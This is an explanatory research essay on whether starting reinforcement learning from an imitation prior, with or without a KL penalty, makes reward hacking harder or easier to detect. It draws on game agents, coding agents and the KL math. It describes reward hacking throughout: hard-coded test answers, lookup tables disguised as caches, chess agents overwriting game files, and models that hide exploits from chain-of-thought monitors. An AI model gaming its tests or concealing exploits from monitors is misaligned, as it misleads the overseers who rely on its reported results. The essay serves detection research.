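# Does starting reinforcement learning from an imitation prior make reward hacking harder or easier to detect?

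## What is an imitation prior, and what counts as detecting reward hacking?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Many of the strongest agents first learn to imitate people, from game records or human text, and the resulting policy is called an imitation prior. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy toward whatever the reward measures, which is seldom exactly what the designers wanted. Reward hacking means getting high reward without doing the intended task. People disagree about whether starting from an imitation prior makes reward hacking easier or harder to detect, partly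 because "prior" and "detect" can each mean several things.

Suppose a company trains a coding agent by rewarding it for passing tests. One task is to write a function that counts the working days between two dates, and the tests check it on six pairs of dates. The agent submits six if-statements, one per pair, each returning the expected number. It gets full marks, but the function is useless for any other pair. The marks are the proxy reward, the score the agent trains on. The true reward would measure what the company wanted, which is a function that counts working days, but nobody computes it during training because there is no practical way to do so.

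Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea precise. Write J for the reward a policy earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In the example, π writes honest code that handles most dates but fails two of the tests, and π′ writes the if-statements. Skalse and colleagues proved that when every possible policy is allowed, including those that choose at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies the same way. So almost any useful proxy has some policy that hacks it. The theorem doesn't cover whether training will find that policy or whether anyone will notice.

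Another definition, from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), measures hacking against a base policy, which here is the imitation prior. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions the base policy produces. Average speed, for example, is a fair proxy for good traffic flow as long as people drive normally. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. By this definition, a coding agent that special-cases one task in ten but honestly solves enough of the others to beat its prior overall has not hacked. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) would count each special-cased task, because it defines hacking as any behaviour that satisfies an evaluation signal without fulfilling the intended task. Its categories range from padding an answer and flattering the user,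 through gaming a test or its surroundings, to rewriting the grader and concealing how a result was produced. Anyone reviewing a single submission needs this broader definition, because the first one depends on average reward across many tasks.

### Learning to imitate

The simplest way to build an imitation prior is behaviour cloning. The designers collect records of situations and what a person did in each, then train the policy to give the person's choice a higher probability. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses the Maia chess networks as its human models. Each network was trained this way on roughly 10 million online games by players in one rating band. In positions from such players, a network's most probable move matches the human one a little over half the time.

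Pretraining a language model is also behaviour cloning, applied to text. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the person to copy is whoever wrote the text. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) explains that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, applied to tokens, is the standard next-token objective. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy example answers, is also imitation.

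An imitation prior makes behavior human-like but not necessarily honest, since some of the people who wrote the training text cut corners. Imitation is also weakest far from the training examples. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) gives the standard illustration, a cloned driving policy that makes small errors and slowly drifts off the road. Reinforcement learning can take an agent into similarly unfamiliar situations, where the prior is a poor guide to what a person would have done.

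### Where the prior enters

The prior may supply only the starting weights. This use, called initialisation, is common in training models to reason at length. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe, drops the penalty for moving away from the prior, on the grounds that a reasoning model's behaviour will move far from the initial model anyway. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of open reasoning projects, lists several that also dropped the penalty and others, such as Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept it and also reported large gains. Even without a penalty, the starting point still influences the trained policy. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes work by Shenfeld and colleagues finding that, among the many policies that would do well on a new task, reinforcement learning tends to settle on one close to the original.

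Alternatively, the designers can charge the policy for departing. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In words: let the trained policy π act, note how many times likelier it was than the prior π₀ to do what it did, take the logarithm, and average over everything π does. As a formula,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln[ π(y) / π₀(y) ],

with the sum running over possible outputs y. The result is zero when the two policies are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

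Suppose the working-days task has only two outcomes, an honest attempt and a special-cased one. If the prior special-cases 1% of the time and the trained policy does so 50% of the time, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99), or 1.96 − 0.34, about 1.61 nats. If the prior had already special-cased 20% of the time, the divergence for the same trained policy would be only 0.22 nats. The measure is also asymmetric. Swapping the two policies in the first case gives 0.64 nats, because the average is then weighted by the prior's outcomes, and the prior rarely special-cases.

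The KL penalty subtracts β times this quantity from the reward, so that training maximises

average proxy reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

With β at 0.1, moving from 1% to 50% special-casing adds a penalty of 0.16. If the reward is 1 for a special-cased answer and 0 for an honest attempt at this hard task, the move raises the expected reward by 0.49, so the penalty is too small to prevent it. With β at 0.5, the penalty would exceed the gain, though a smaller move might still increase net reward.

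The penalty is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the proxy is a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty is used because a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The reward is usually given once, at the end of an answer, while the penalty applies to every token. The reference policy is often the model after supervised fine-tuning, but Lambert notes that it can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning, in which case the penalty keeps the policy close to a model that is no longer purely an imitator.

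An imitation prior can also constrain a program as it chooses each move, however the program was trained. Game programs often search through possible lines of play before they move, and Jacob and colleagues added a penalty to this search for moves that people are unlikely to make. In their version for the board game Diplomacy, each player's score is the game reward minus λ times the KL divergence from an "anchor" policy cloned from people. Play stays close to the human model when λ is large and depends mostly on the reward when λ is small.

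Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, interpret the KL divergence in terms of detection. Suppose an observer sees some actions and wonders whether the trained policy or the prior produced them. If the trained policy did, the KL divergence is the amount of evidence for this that the observer should expect to get. A KL penalty therefore discourages the policy from being distinguishable from the prior.

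### What a detector looks at

An engineer who suspects the coding agent can start by reading its output, and will see six if-statements in the function. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) points out that human inspection does not scale, and that using language models instead can be unreliable and expensive. In RLHF, human judgements of output also supply the reward, so a hack may work because it fools the people who would have to catch it.

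Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model, called a monitor, can read this chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes a monitor as an automated system that reads the reasoning and other relevant information and flags anything suspicious. In the example, the monitor would look for a remark about matching the expected values instead of working out the holidays.

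A statistical comparison doesn't require anyone to understand the code. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave their detectors a trusted policy whose behaviour people had judged acceptable, and measured how much an unknown policy's action probabilities differed from it in the same situations. A large difference suggested hacking. The results were mixed, and every measure they tabulated did poorly on at least one task. Their trusted policies were small trained networks, but an imitation prior could be used instead. The detector would then measure much the same difference that a KL penalty reduces.

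Researchers can also look for hacking in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes each token. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned open models on examples of hacking and, separately, on ordinary instructions. They then trained simple classifiers to tell the two apart using the models' activations. In principle, this could catch a hack that isn't evident in the code or the reasoning, but it requires examples of hacking first.

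Finally, researchers can check for reward hacking with a better measure of the true reward, one the agent never trains on. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, from the coding agents. The six if-statements would immediately fail hidden tests that used new dates. But hidden tests check only a sample of what the designers want. In three cases, the agent Claude Code passed them all with a shortcut that did not solve the general problem, and some honest solutions failed one hidden test because they missed an edge case or ran too slowly.

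### What "easier to detect" can mean

Detecting reward hacking can mean recognizing that a single submission is a hack. Six if-statements that return hard-coded answers are easy to recognize, but the same answers in a tidy table, with a comment describing it as a cache for frequent queries, might not be. We must also specify whether detection includes attempted shortcuts or only successful exploits, which *hacktrace* (2026) distinguishes. Gabor and colleagues saw Claude Code hard-code a few test cases and still fail the visible tests. A check for suspiciously high scores would miss that attempt.

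A change in the policy can show up across many episodes even when no single episode is clear evidence of hacking. If lookup tables appear in one submission out of a hundred early in training and in half of them later, anyone who counts the tables will notice. Pan and colleagues trained a policy to steer a car joining a highway, with average traffic speed as the proxy, and the larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp so that the main road never slowed down. Cars sometimes wait on ramps, so the policy looks plainly broken only once it's clear that the car never merges. Comparison helps automated judges too. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) asked language models to find hacks in 517 coding transcripts. The best model's detection score, which counts both misses and false alarms, rose from 45%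 when it read transcripts singly to 63% when it read them in groups.

But someone has to think of lookup tables before they can count them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants known loopholes in a task so that software can flag their use with certainty, but this guarantee covers only the hacks its designers specified. Knowing what to look for is different from recognising it, and an imitation prior could plausibly make one easier and the other harder. Human-like cheating may be easy to anticipate, because people have long cheated on tests, but still hard to spot in any one case.

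### Two views of the prior

One view is that an imitation prior helps keep a model's behaviour readable to people. Korbak and colleagues argue that pretraining gives language models a strong "natural language prior", so they use the chain of thought much as people use language, and that on hard enough tasks they have to do some of their thinking there. Misbehaving models have often stated their plans in the chain of thought. By contrast, Jacob and colleagues note that people struggle to understand the moves of game agents trained without human data, even when they can question the program's analysis interactively. On this view, a KL penalty is a further safeguard because it discourages gibberish and private codes. But Korbak and colleagues caution that the incriminating part of the reasoning may stay out of the text, and that heavy training on outcomes alone may erode legibility.

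The opposing view is that the prior favors exploits that look like normal work. If training penalizes unlikely outputs, then of two hacks that earn the same reward, the one closer to ordinary human output gets the smaller penalty, so training may favor the table with the innocent comment over the row of if-statements. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that when RLHF produces nonsense, the policy has clearly hacked the proxy, whereas mediocre but not obviously bad output is much harder to classify. A prior that rules out nonsense leaves these harder cases. The worry also applies to the model's reasoning. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in June 2026 that models it trained with a KL penalty learned to exploit coding tests without mentioning the exploit in their chains of thought. The team had not expected this and found it while reading transcripts by hand.

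These views conflict less than they appear to. Much of the first concerns whether a reader can follow what the agent is doing, and much of the second concerns whether anything in it would strike that reader as odd. An exploit can be easy to follow and still look like honest work. The direct test would be to train the same agent on the same flawed reward with and without a human prior, then count the exploits each detector catches. Something close to this is possible in games but hardly possible with language models, because a network that had never seen text would be very unlikely to find a working program by chance, let alone a way to cheat on its tests. With language models, researchers can instead compare policies kept close to the prior with policies allowed to drift from it.

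## Does starting from human play keep a game agent's exploits recognisable?

A game agent can become strong without ever seeing a person play, so researchers can examine its exploits and ask how much human examples would have changed them. They can also watch replays and, in many games, check the agent against a score it wasn't trained on. However, most of the experiments were not designed to study detection, so their evidence about it is often incidental.

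### Agents that never saw a person play

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not directly for progressing around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score by reinforcement learning. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the agent found a secluded lagoon with three targets that reappear after being knocked over. It circled there, timing each lap to hit the targets as they came back, and repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It scored 20% higher on average than human players.

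Viewers know what a race looks like, so a few seconds of video are enough for them to notice a burning boat going round in circles, without special tools. But the boat's score was better than a human's, so an engineer who read only a table of results would have thought it was racing well.

The post suggests learning from demonstrations as one remedy, since nearly everyone would try to finish the race and an imitator would do the same. That remedy replaces the reward with imitation. If the designers then trained the imitator on the same score, staying in the lagoon would still earn more points than finishing the race. Starting from human play would make the agent less likely to stumble on the lagoon, but would not make it leave once it was there.

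In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents from scratch to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them, and seekers earned the reverse. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to jump in, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them in place.

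The researchers thought that would be the last stage. But after 380 million games in all, the seekers began bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp onto the box, and riding the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they weren't touching the floor, and a box moved with the agent gripping it. Quanta Magazine reported that the team had predicted the chasing and the forts but not this "box surfing". Other agents exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics, and some hiders fled the play area behind a screen of boxes.

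Box surfing is obvious in replays but was much less visible in the team's statistics, which tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. When surfing appeared, box movement during the main part of the game rose only slightly. The hiders responded by locking every box before building, which showed up more clearly as a rise in locked boxes. Reward was a poor guide too, because the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had found this defence. Baker and colleagues warn that judging agents by watching them will become intractable as environments grow, and that good statistics will become harder to design and take more work.

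None of this play came from human examples, yet much of it looks familiar. In a post on the experiment, OpenAI compared these agents with others rewarded only for reaching situations they had rarely visited. Those others moved objects around with no apparent purpose, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. A viewer can recognise a shelter because the game gives an agent the same reason to build one that a person would have. The exploit, too, has a plain English name. So behaviour learned without a human prior can still be readable, and a familiar goal in a familiar-looking world can help make it so.

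OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which an agent begins by acting at random. From time to time, a person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. The agent trains on a reward model fitted to these choices. In one task, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to block the camera's view of it in a way that looked like a grasp.

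This policy had no human prior, but it still fooled human judges because their approval was the reward. Training kept whichever of the hand's random movements looked like a grasp from that camera. An exploit can therefore resemble honest work because the prior made human-looking behaviour likely from the start, or because the reward selected for it later. Removing the prior would prevent only the first of these.

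The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth. They did not change the learning method. Google DeepMind (2017), which developed the method with OpenAI, stressed that a person can spot and correct undesired behaviour while reviewing only about 0.1% of what the agent does. That is true of the burning boat, but the hand's exploit worked on the people reviewing the clips, so more clips from the same camera would not have helped.

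### Demonstrations and a learned reward

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added human demonstrations to this method in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They used recordings of an expert game tester playing nine Atari games, with three to nine episodes per game. The policy first learned to imitate the tester, then trained on a reward model without access to the game's own score. With both demonstrations and preferences, it beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

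The demonstrations also influenced later training. They stayed permanently in the pool of experience from which the agent learned, and a term in the training objective pushed the estimated value of the tester's action above that of every other action by a fixed margin. Like a KL penalty, this term kept pulling the agent toward human play, though it took a different form. When the researchers phased it out during training, scores improved in Enduro, a driving game in which the agent could outplay the tester, but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent needed the tester's example to make progress.

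To examine the reward models, Ibarz and colleagues froze those from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward climbed while the actual game score collapsed, because the agents had found loopholes in the reward model. They trace these loopholes partly to timing. The model tracked the true score fairly well over long stretches of play, but over a second or two it was imprecise about when a reward was due, which an agent could exploit.

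The researchers caught this by plotting the predicted reward against the game score, which they could do only because Atari games keep a score, which they had hidden from the agent. Anyone who saw only the predicted reward would have seen steady improvement. The paper did not test whether a viewer could have recognised the loopholes from video alone, so it is better evidence that agents with human examples can hack than that their hacks are easy or hard to see.

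Even that depends on what "from scratch" means in a figure caption describing the frozen-reward agents. It could mean without demonstrations or just with a fresh network, and the second reading is more likely. According to an appendix, all experiments use the same demonstrations for each game, although the paper's no-demonstration baseline is an obvious exception. Stronger evidence is that agents that learned from preferences alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, so without demonstrations the frozen-reward agents would probably have had no score to lose. If that reading is right, neither a human start nor a continuing pull toward human play prevented the hacking.

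When the reward model kept learning alongside the agent, the hacking did not last. Once an exploit became common in the agent's play, clips of it were compared with clips of better play and lost, so the reward model learned to score it lower. The game score still sometimes fell temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when the comparisons contained errors. The researchers found persistent hacking only when the reward model was frozen, and concluded that keeping a human in the loop is an effective defence in Atari games.

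In most of these runs, a program stood in for the human and compared clips by their true game score, so it could not be fooled by something like a fake grasp. When people gave the feedback instead, results were similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about winning points, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and taking an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, which the game itself doesn't punish, and the agent became passive. These agents had also learned from demonstrations. The continuing human feedback caused these problems, so more of it would probably not have fixed them.

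Seaquest, a submarine game, comes closest to a like-for-like comparison of agents trained with and without demonstrations. Neither kind learned to resurface. The researchers had removed the breaks between games and added a small penalty at the end of each one, which was less than the agents gained from the extra time they could spend shooting. The tester averaged about 74,000 points, while the agents scored roughly 1,000 without demonstrations and 500 with the fullest use of them. The failure to resurface is easy to spot in either case, and the demonstrations seem to have made no difference to whether it occurred.

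### A human start and a human anchor

In the Atari work, human examples supplied the starting point and also kept influencing the agent during later training, so it is hard to say how much each role contributed. Experiments with the board game Diplomacy separate the two better. Seven players compete for a majority of 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, and a player can order a unit to support another player's move. In the "no-press" version players cannot talk, so they can propose an alliance only through their orders. An agent that doesn't share people's habits will misread those signals.

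Jacob and colleagues call their anchored search piKL, and its λ sets how strongly the human anchor pulls on play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built this search into training. On each turn the program runs many rounds of simulated choices. In each round it picks an action a, meaning one order for every unit, with probability

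π(a) ∝ exp{ [Q(a) + λ ln τ(a)] / (κ + λ) }.

Q(a) is the average reward that the action would have earned against the other players' choices so far, and τ(a) is the action's probability under the human anchor. The term κ shrinks as the rounds go on, and once it is negligible, the formula becomes τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ). The search then multiplies the human probability of an action by a factor that grows exponentially with Q(a).

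Suppose people choose a routine action 90% of the time and an odd one 1% of the time, and the odd one is worth 0.05 more, or five percentage points of the final score. With λ at 0.1, the extra value makes the odd action about 1.65 times as likely relative to the routine one, raising the ratio from 1/90 to about 1/55. With λ at 0.01, the factor is 148, and the odd action becomes more likely than the routine one. At 0.0001, the search picks the odd action essentially every time. How human the play looks therefore depends heavily on λ and on how much an unusual action gains. The same exponential weighting determines which exploits remain under a KL penalty in training.

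Bakhtin and colleagues used a range of λ values instead of a single one, so that the search would allow for players who stick to human habits to different degrees. During training, their agent Diplodocus played against itself, used this search on every turn, and trained its networks on the results. The Diplodocus-High version used λ values of 0.01 and 0.1. Diplodocus-Low used 0.0001 and 0.1, which let some of its choices stay much less close to human play.

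They compared these with agents whose search had no anchor. DORA started from random networks, while DNVI used much the same training but started from networks that had learned to imitate people. A variant, DNVI-NPU, also started from imitation but, to limit drift, kept its updated move-proposing network out of self-play until training was over. The researchers ran 1,000 games per agent, filling the seven seats at random from a pool of the agent under test and eight baselines built on human imitation. With seven players, an equal share of the points would be 14.3%.

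| Agent | What it took from human play | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Nothing | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting networks | 15% |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting networks, with updated move proposals kept out of self-play | 20% |
| Diplodocus-High | Human anchor throughout training | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Human anchor throughout training | 29% |

Each score has a standard error of about one percentage point. Starting from human play helped little by itself, but agents that stayed close to human play did much better among these players.

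The researchers also measured drift from human play directly, by checking how often each agent's most probable action matched the person's in about 630 human games they had set aside. DORA and DNVI both moved away from human play as training went on, while Diplodocus-High improved its score substantially and still matched human moves at a high rate. Starting from human play was therefore not enough to keep DNVI playing like people.

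This result measures human-likeness, not hacking. The agents trained on the real Diplomacy score, so they had no flawed proxy to exploit, and DNVI's unusual orders were not cheating. The result matters for detection because people usually look for exploits in a game by watching for play that seems wrong. In an agent like DNVI, training can gradually remove the human habits that make this judgement possible. A human start may therefore not keep an agent's play recognisable if training runs for long enough and nothing keeps the agent close to human play.

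Three expert players judged more directly how human the agents seemed. Each reviewed seven games from each of four agents, with the names hidden. Two chose Diplodocus-High as the most human-like, and the other chose Diplodocus-Low. One expert called Diplodocus-High "a boring human, but a human nonetheless", described DORA as very non-human, and thought DORA's opening as Russia was "bonkers". However, the experts compared the agents only with one another and did not have to distinguish them from human players.

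The experts also disagreed about whether odd play was good play. One thought Diplodocus-Low was exceptional, while another thought it was very weak and complained that it abandoned its own position for "questionable adventures". The third noticed moves that nobody would expect from a person but that were stronger than a person's. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, Diplodocus-Low had the second-highest average score among regular players, so at least one expert saw unusual play and misjudged it. Someone who notices strange play still has to work out whether it is a blunder, a new idea or an exploit.

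Suppose the software that resolves the orders had a bug that let an unusual combination of supports capture a province. The combination might go unnoticed among the many peculiar orders in one of DORA's games, but it would stand out more in a Diplodocus game. Diplodocus might still use it. When it chose its own actions in these experiments, it used a λ of 0.0001 on every turn after the first, so the anchor had little effect on its choices. Much of its human style presumably comes instead from the value estimates it learned in training and from the network that proposes up to 30 likely actions per player for the search to consider. If the network proposed the bug-exploiting orders, the search would probably choose them. If those orders looked like an ordinary alliance, the human-like play around them would make them harder to notice. Nobody has run this experiment, and whether human-like play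 made the exploit easier or harder to detect could depend on the bug.

Results from chess and Go show that an agent can gain a lot of reward while looking slightly more human, so human-like play does not mean that little has changed. Jacob and colleagues added search to policies cloned from human games and varied how strongly the clone guided it. For chess players rated 1900 to 1999, the cloned policy alone predicted 53.2% of moves. Moderate search raised this to 54.3%, while search guided much less by the clone lowered it to 52.4%. Some settings won more than 90% of games against the cloned policy and also predicted human moves better than it did. The gain in chess was legitimate, but a detector that only counted how often an agent's moves matched a person's would not have registered it, and might also miss an exploit that needed only a few unusual moves.

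Designers have often used human priors in games for reasons unrelated to readability. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, is the best-known case. According to Google DeepMind (2019), its training league started only with agents already trained by supervised learning, and AlphaStar later ranked above 99.8% of active players. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* explains that they started from human play because simple self-play has no practical chance of discovering new strategies in a game that large. AlphaStar also had a KL term toward human play. Bakhtin and colleagues note that such terms have typically been used to make learning more efficient and help exploration, not to model people better. A designer who tunes the term for those purposes will accept any amount of drift that wins games. A KL term in a training recipe is therefore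 weak evidence that the agent remains easy to follow.

### Language-model agents in games

An agent built on a language model has a broader human prior, because its training text covers how people both play and cheat at games. The agent may also be able to act outside the game. In a Palisade Research study that Fortune (2025) reported, many of the language models playing chess cheated, either by letting the chess engine Stockfish choose their moves or by overwriting the game's files.

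These are recognisable kinds of cheating. Chess players know about consulting an engine, and rewriting the record of a game is cruder still. Someone with a log of the agent's commands would understand either immediately, whereas the hide-and-seek team had to work out what their surfing seekers were doing. Someone with only the list of moves would find the cheating much harder to spot, because a strong engine's moves look like very good chess. The human prior makes the idea behind the exploit familiar, but the observer still needs to be able to see where the cheating happens.

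*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) put one hider and one seeker, both run by a pretrained model, into a variant of the 2019 hide-and-seek environment. The agents saw first-person images and acted by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, they reviewed the games and wrote lessons into a "playbook" that later agents inherited. Hiders were building shelters by round 4 and seekers were using ramps to cross walls by round 10, which had taken the 2019 agents about 25 million and 100 million games respectively. Chi and colleagues caution that this is not a ratio of learning speeds, because their agents already knew what ramps and walls are for.

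The agents improved through their notes rather than through reinforcement learning, and the researchers did not test for exploits. Still, the set-up suggests two ways a human prior could matter. The playbooks are in ordinary language for other agents to read and check, so a seeker that found a flaw in the physics might well describe it there. The prior also led the agents quickly to strategies that people would think of. Ten rounds come to only 50 games, whereas the 2019 seekers played 380 million before they surfed a box. To learn whether a pretrained seeker would find such an exploit and write it down, researchers would have to give it a reason to keep searching after the ramps had worked.

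## Which exploits does a KL penalty let through?

Training with a KL penalty leads to the same exponential rule as the search in the Diplomacy agent Diplodocus, with the proxy reward in place of the game value. We can use this rule to calculate which exploits gain enough proxy reward to outweigh their penalty. Whether anyone would notice those exploits depends on which behaviors the prior makes likely.

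### The best policy under the penalty

Let r(y) be the proxy reward for an output y, such as a complete coding submission. Written out as sums, the penalised objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β Σ π(y) · ln[ π(y) / π₀(y) ].

To find the best policy, multiply each prior probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by a constant Z so that the results sum to one:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z. Put this in place of r(y) in the first formula, and the prior cancels out:

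J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for the whole sequence of states in an agent's episode, so the result isn't limited to single answers.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as a Bayesian update. Such an update starts with a prior probability for each possibility, multiplies it by a number that measures how well the possibility fits the evidence, and rescales. Here the imitation prior supplies the prior probabilities, exp(r(y)/β) is the number that multiplies them, and the trained policy is the result. A smaller β gives the reward more weight.

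This reading explains why a penalised model stays fluent and varied. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward, or on several that tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, so the penalty is useful even when there is nothing to hack.

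But the Bayesian interpretation only shows how the policy should change given the reward, not whether the reward is accurate. If the tests give full marks to a lookup table, the update treats that score as evidence for the lookup table.

### Likely and unlikely exploits

Suppose β is 0.1 and the coding agent from the working-days task has two exploits available, each with a reward of 1. One is the tidy lookup table, which the prior would submit 1% of the time. The other, which the prior would submit one time in a million, is an obscure string of symbols that crashes the test program and makes the grader record a pass. Because the rewards are equal, the exponential factors cancel, and the best policy submits the lookup table 10,000 times as often as the string, the same ratio as under the prior.

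The odd exploit would become as likely as the common one only if it earned about 0.92 more reward, because solving exp(extra/0.1) = 10,000 gives extra = 0.1 × ln 10,000. In general, offsetting each tenfold drop in prior probability takes β × ln 10 of extra reward, which is 0.23 in this example.

Honest work gets no special treatment. Suppose the task is hard, perhaps because the function must handle regional holidays in a dozen countries, and the prior writes working code only once in a thousand attempts. Working code also earns 1, and a failed attempt earns nothing. The best policy then looks like this:

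| Outcome | Prior | Best policy, β = 0.5 | Best policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt that fails | 98.9% | 92.4% | 0.4% |
| Working code | 0.1% | 0.7% | 9.1% |
| Lookup table | 1% | 6.9% | 90.5% |
| Odd exploit | 0.0001% | 0.0007% | 0.009% |

The lookup table is 10 times as common as working code at both penalty settings. A stronger penalty makes both rarer and failures more common, but it doesn't change the ratio of lookup tables to working code. On an easy task that the prior solves half the time, honest code would be 50 times as common as the lookup table. A penalised agent should therefore hack mostly on tasks it can't solve honestly. To make the two equally common on the hard task, the designers would have to cut the lookup table's reward by 0.23, which they could do with a hidden check that gave it zero marks 23% of the time.

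The penalty favours exploits that are common in the prior, and these may not look honest. Plain if-statements are clumsy, but programmers do write them, and a careful disguise may be much rarer. If the prior produced plain if-statements 2% of the time and a disguised table 0.1% of the time, the penalty would favour the if-statements by 20 to 1. Training would favour a disguised exploit only if disguises were common in the prior, or if hacks that a grader recognises earned less reward.

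The formula describes the policy that training aims for, which real training may never reach. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the agent tries. In 100,000 submissions, the prior would produce about 1,000 lookup tables, but there is a 90% chance that it would never produce the odd exploit. So starting from the prior steers an agent towards exploits that are likely under the prior, even without a penalty.

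*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a KL penalty can also work by keeping the model from finding an exploit. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on programming problems with a flawed grader. A submission could define its own test function, and the grader gave full marks as long as that function ran without an error. Before training, the model never used this loophole in their evaluation. After reinforcement learning without a penalty, it used the loophole in 42% to 55% of its responses, depending on the system prompt. After training with an ordinary KL penalty of weight 0.05, it never used the loophole.

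The formula alone would not predict that zero. If the weight acted exactly like β and the loophole added 1 to the reward, the exponential factor would be about 485 million. Even a very rare exploit should then have become the usual response on problems the model couldn't solve. The penalised model probably never tried the loophole often enough for training to reinforce it. The penalty also blocked most of the useful learning, since accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's.

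People often argue informally that a KL penalty constrains a model's sentences but not its plans. The text stays in natural English, but the model can still write pages of sensible prose that lead up to a blatant hack. The arithmetic supports much of this. The divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token. If a model always writes in a private code whose tokens each have a probability of one in a thousand under the prior, each token adds 6.9 nats. 100 tokens add 690 nats, and with β at 0.1 the penalty is 69. If the model instead always chooses a plan that the prior follows 1% of the time, and then writes what the prior would write after making that choice, it adds 4.6 nats once, a penalty of 0.46.

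So the KL penalty is far larger for gibberish than for a change of plan, and the same would be true of a written chain of thought if designers penalised that too. But a change of plan still incurs some penalty. Always choosing a plan that the prior follows one time in a million adds 13.8 nats, and the resulting penalty of 1.38 is larger than the reward from the exploit.

### What happens as the policy moves away

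Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models. They then trained language models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

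The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

gold score = d · (a − b ln d),

where a and b are constants fitted to each setting. By this formula, the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value when d is e times as large. The policy loses everything it gained by the time its KL divergence is about 7.4 times what it was at the peak.

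Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the original model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from that model is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives a divergence of about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL for a similar improvement. They conclude that KL is a poor way to compare how much optimisation two methods have done. They add that a very small but well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially while keeping KL low.

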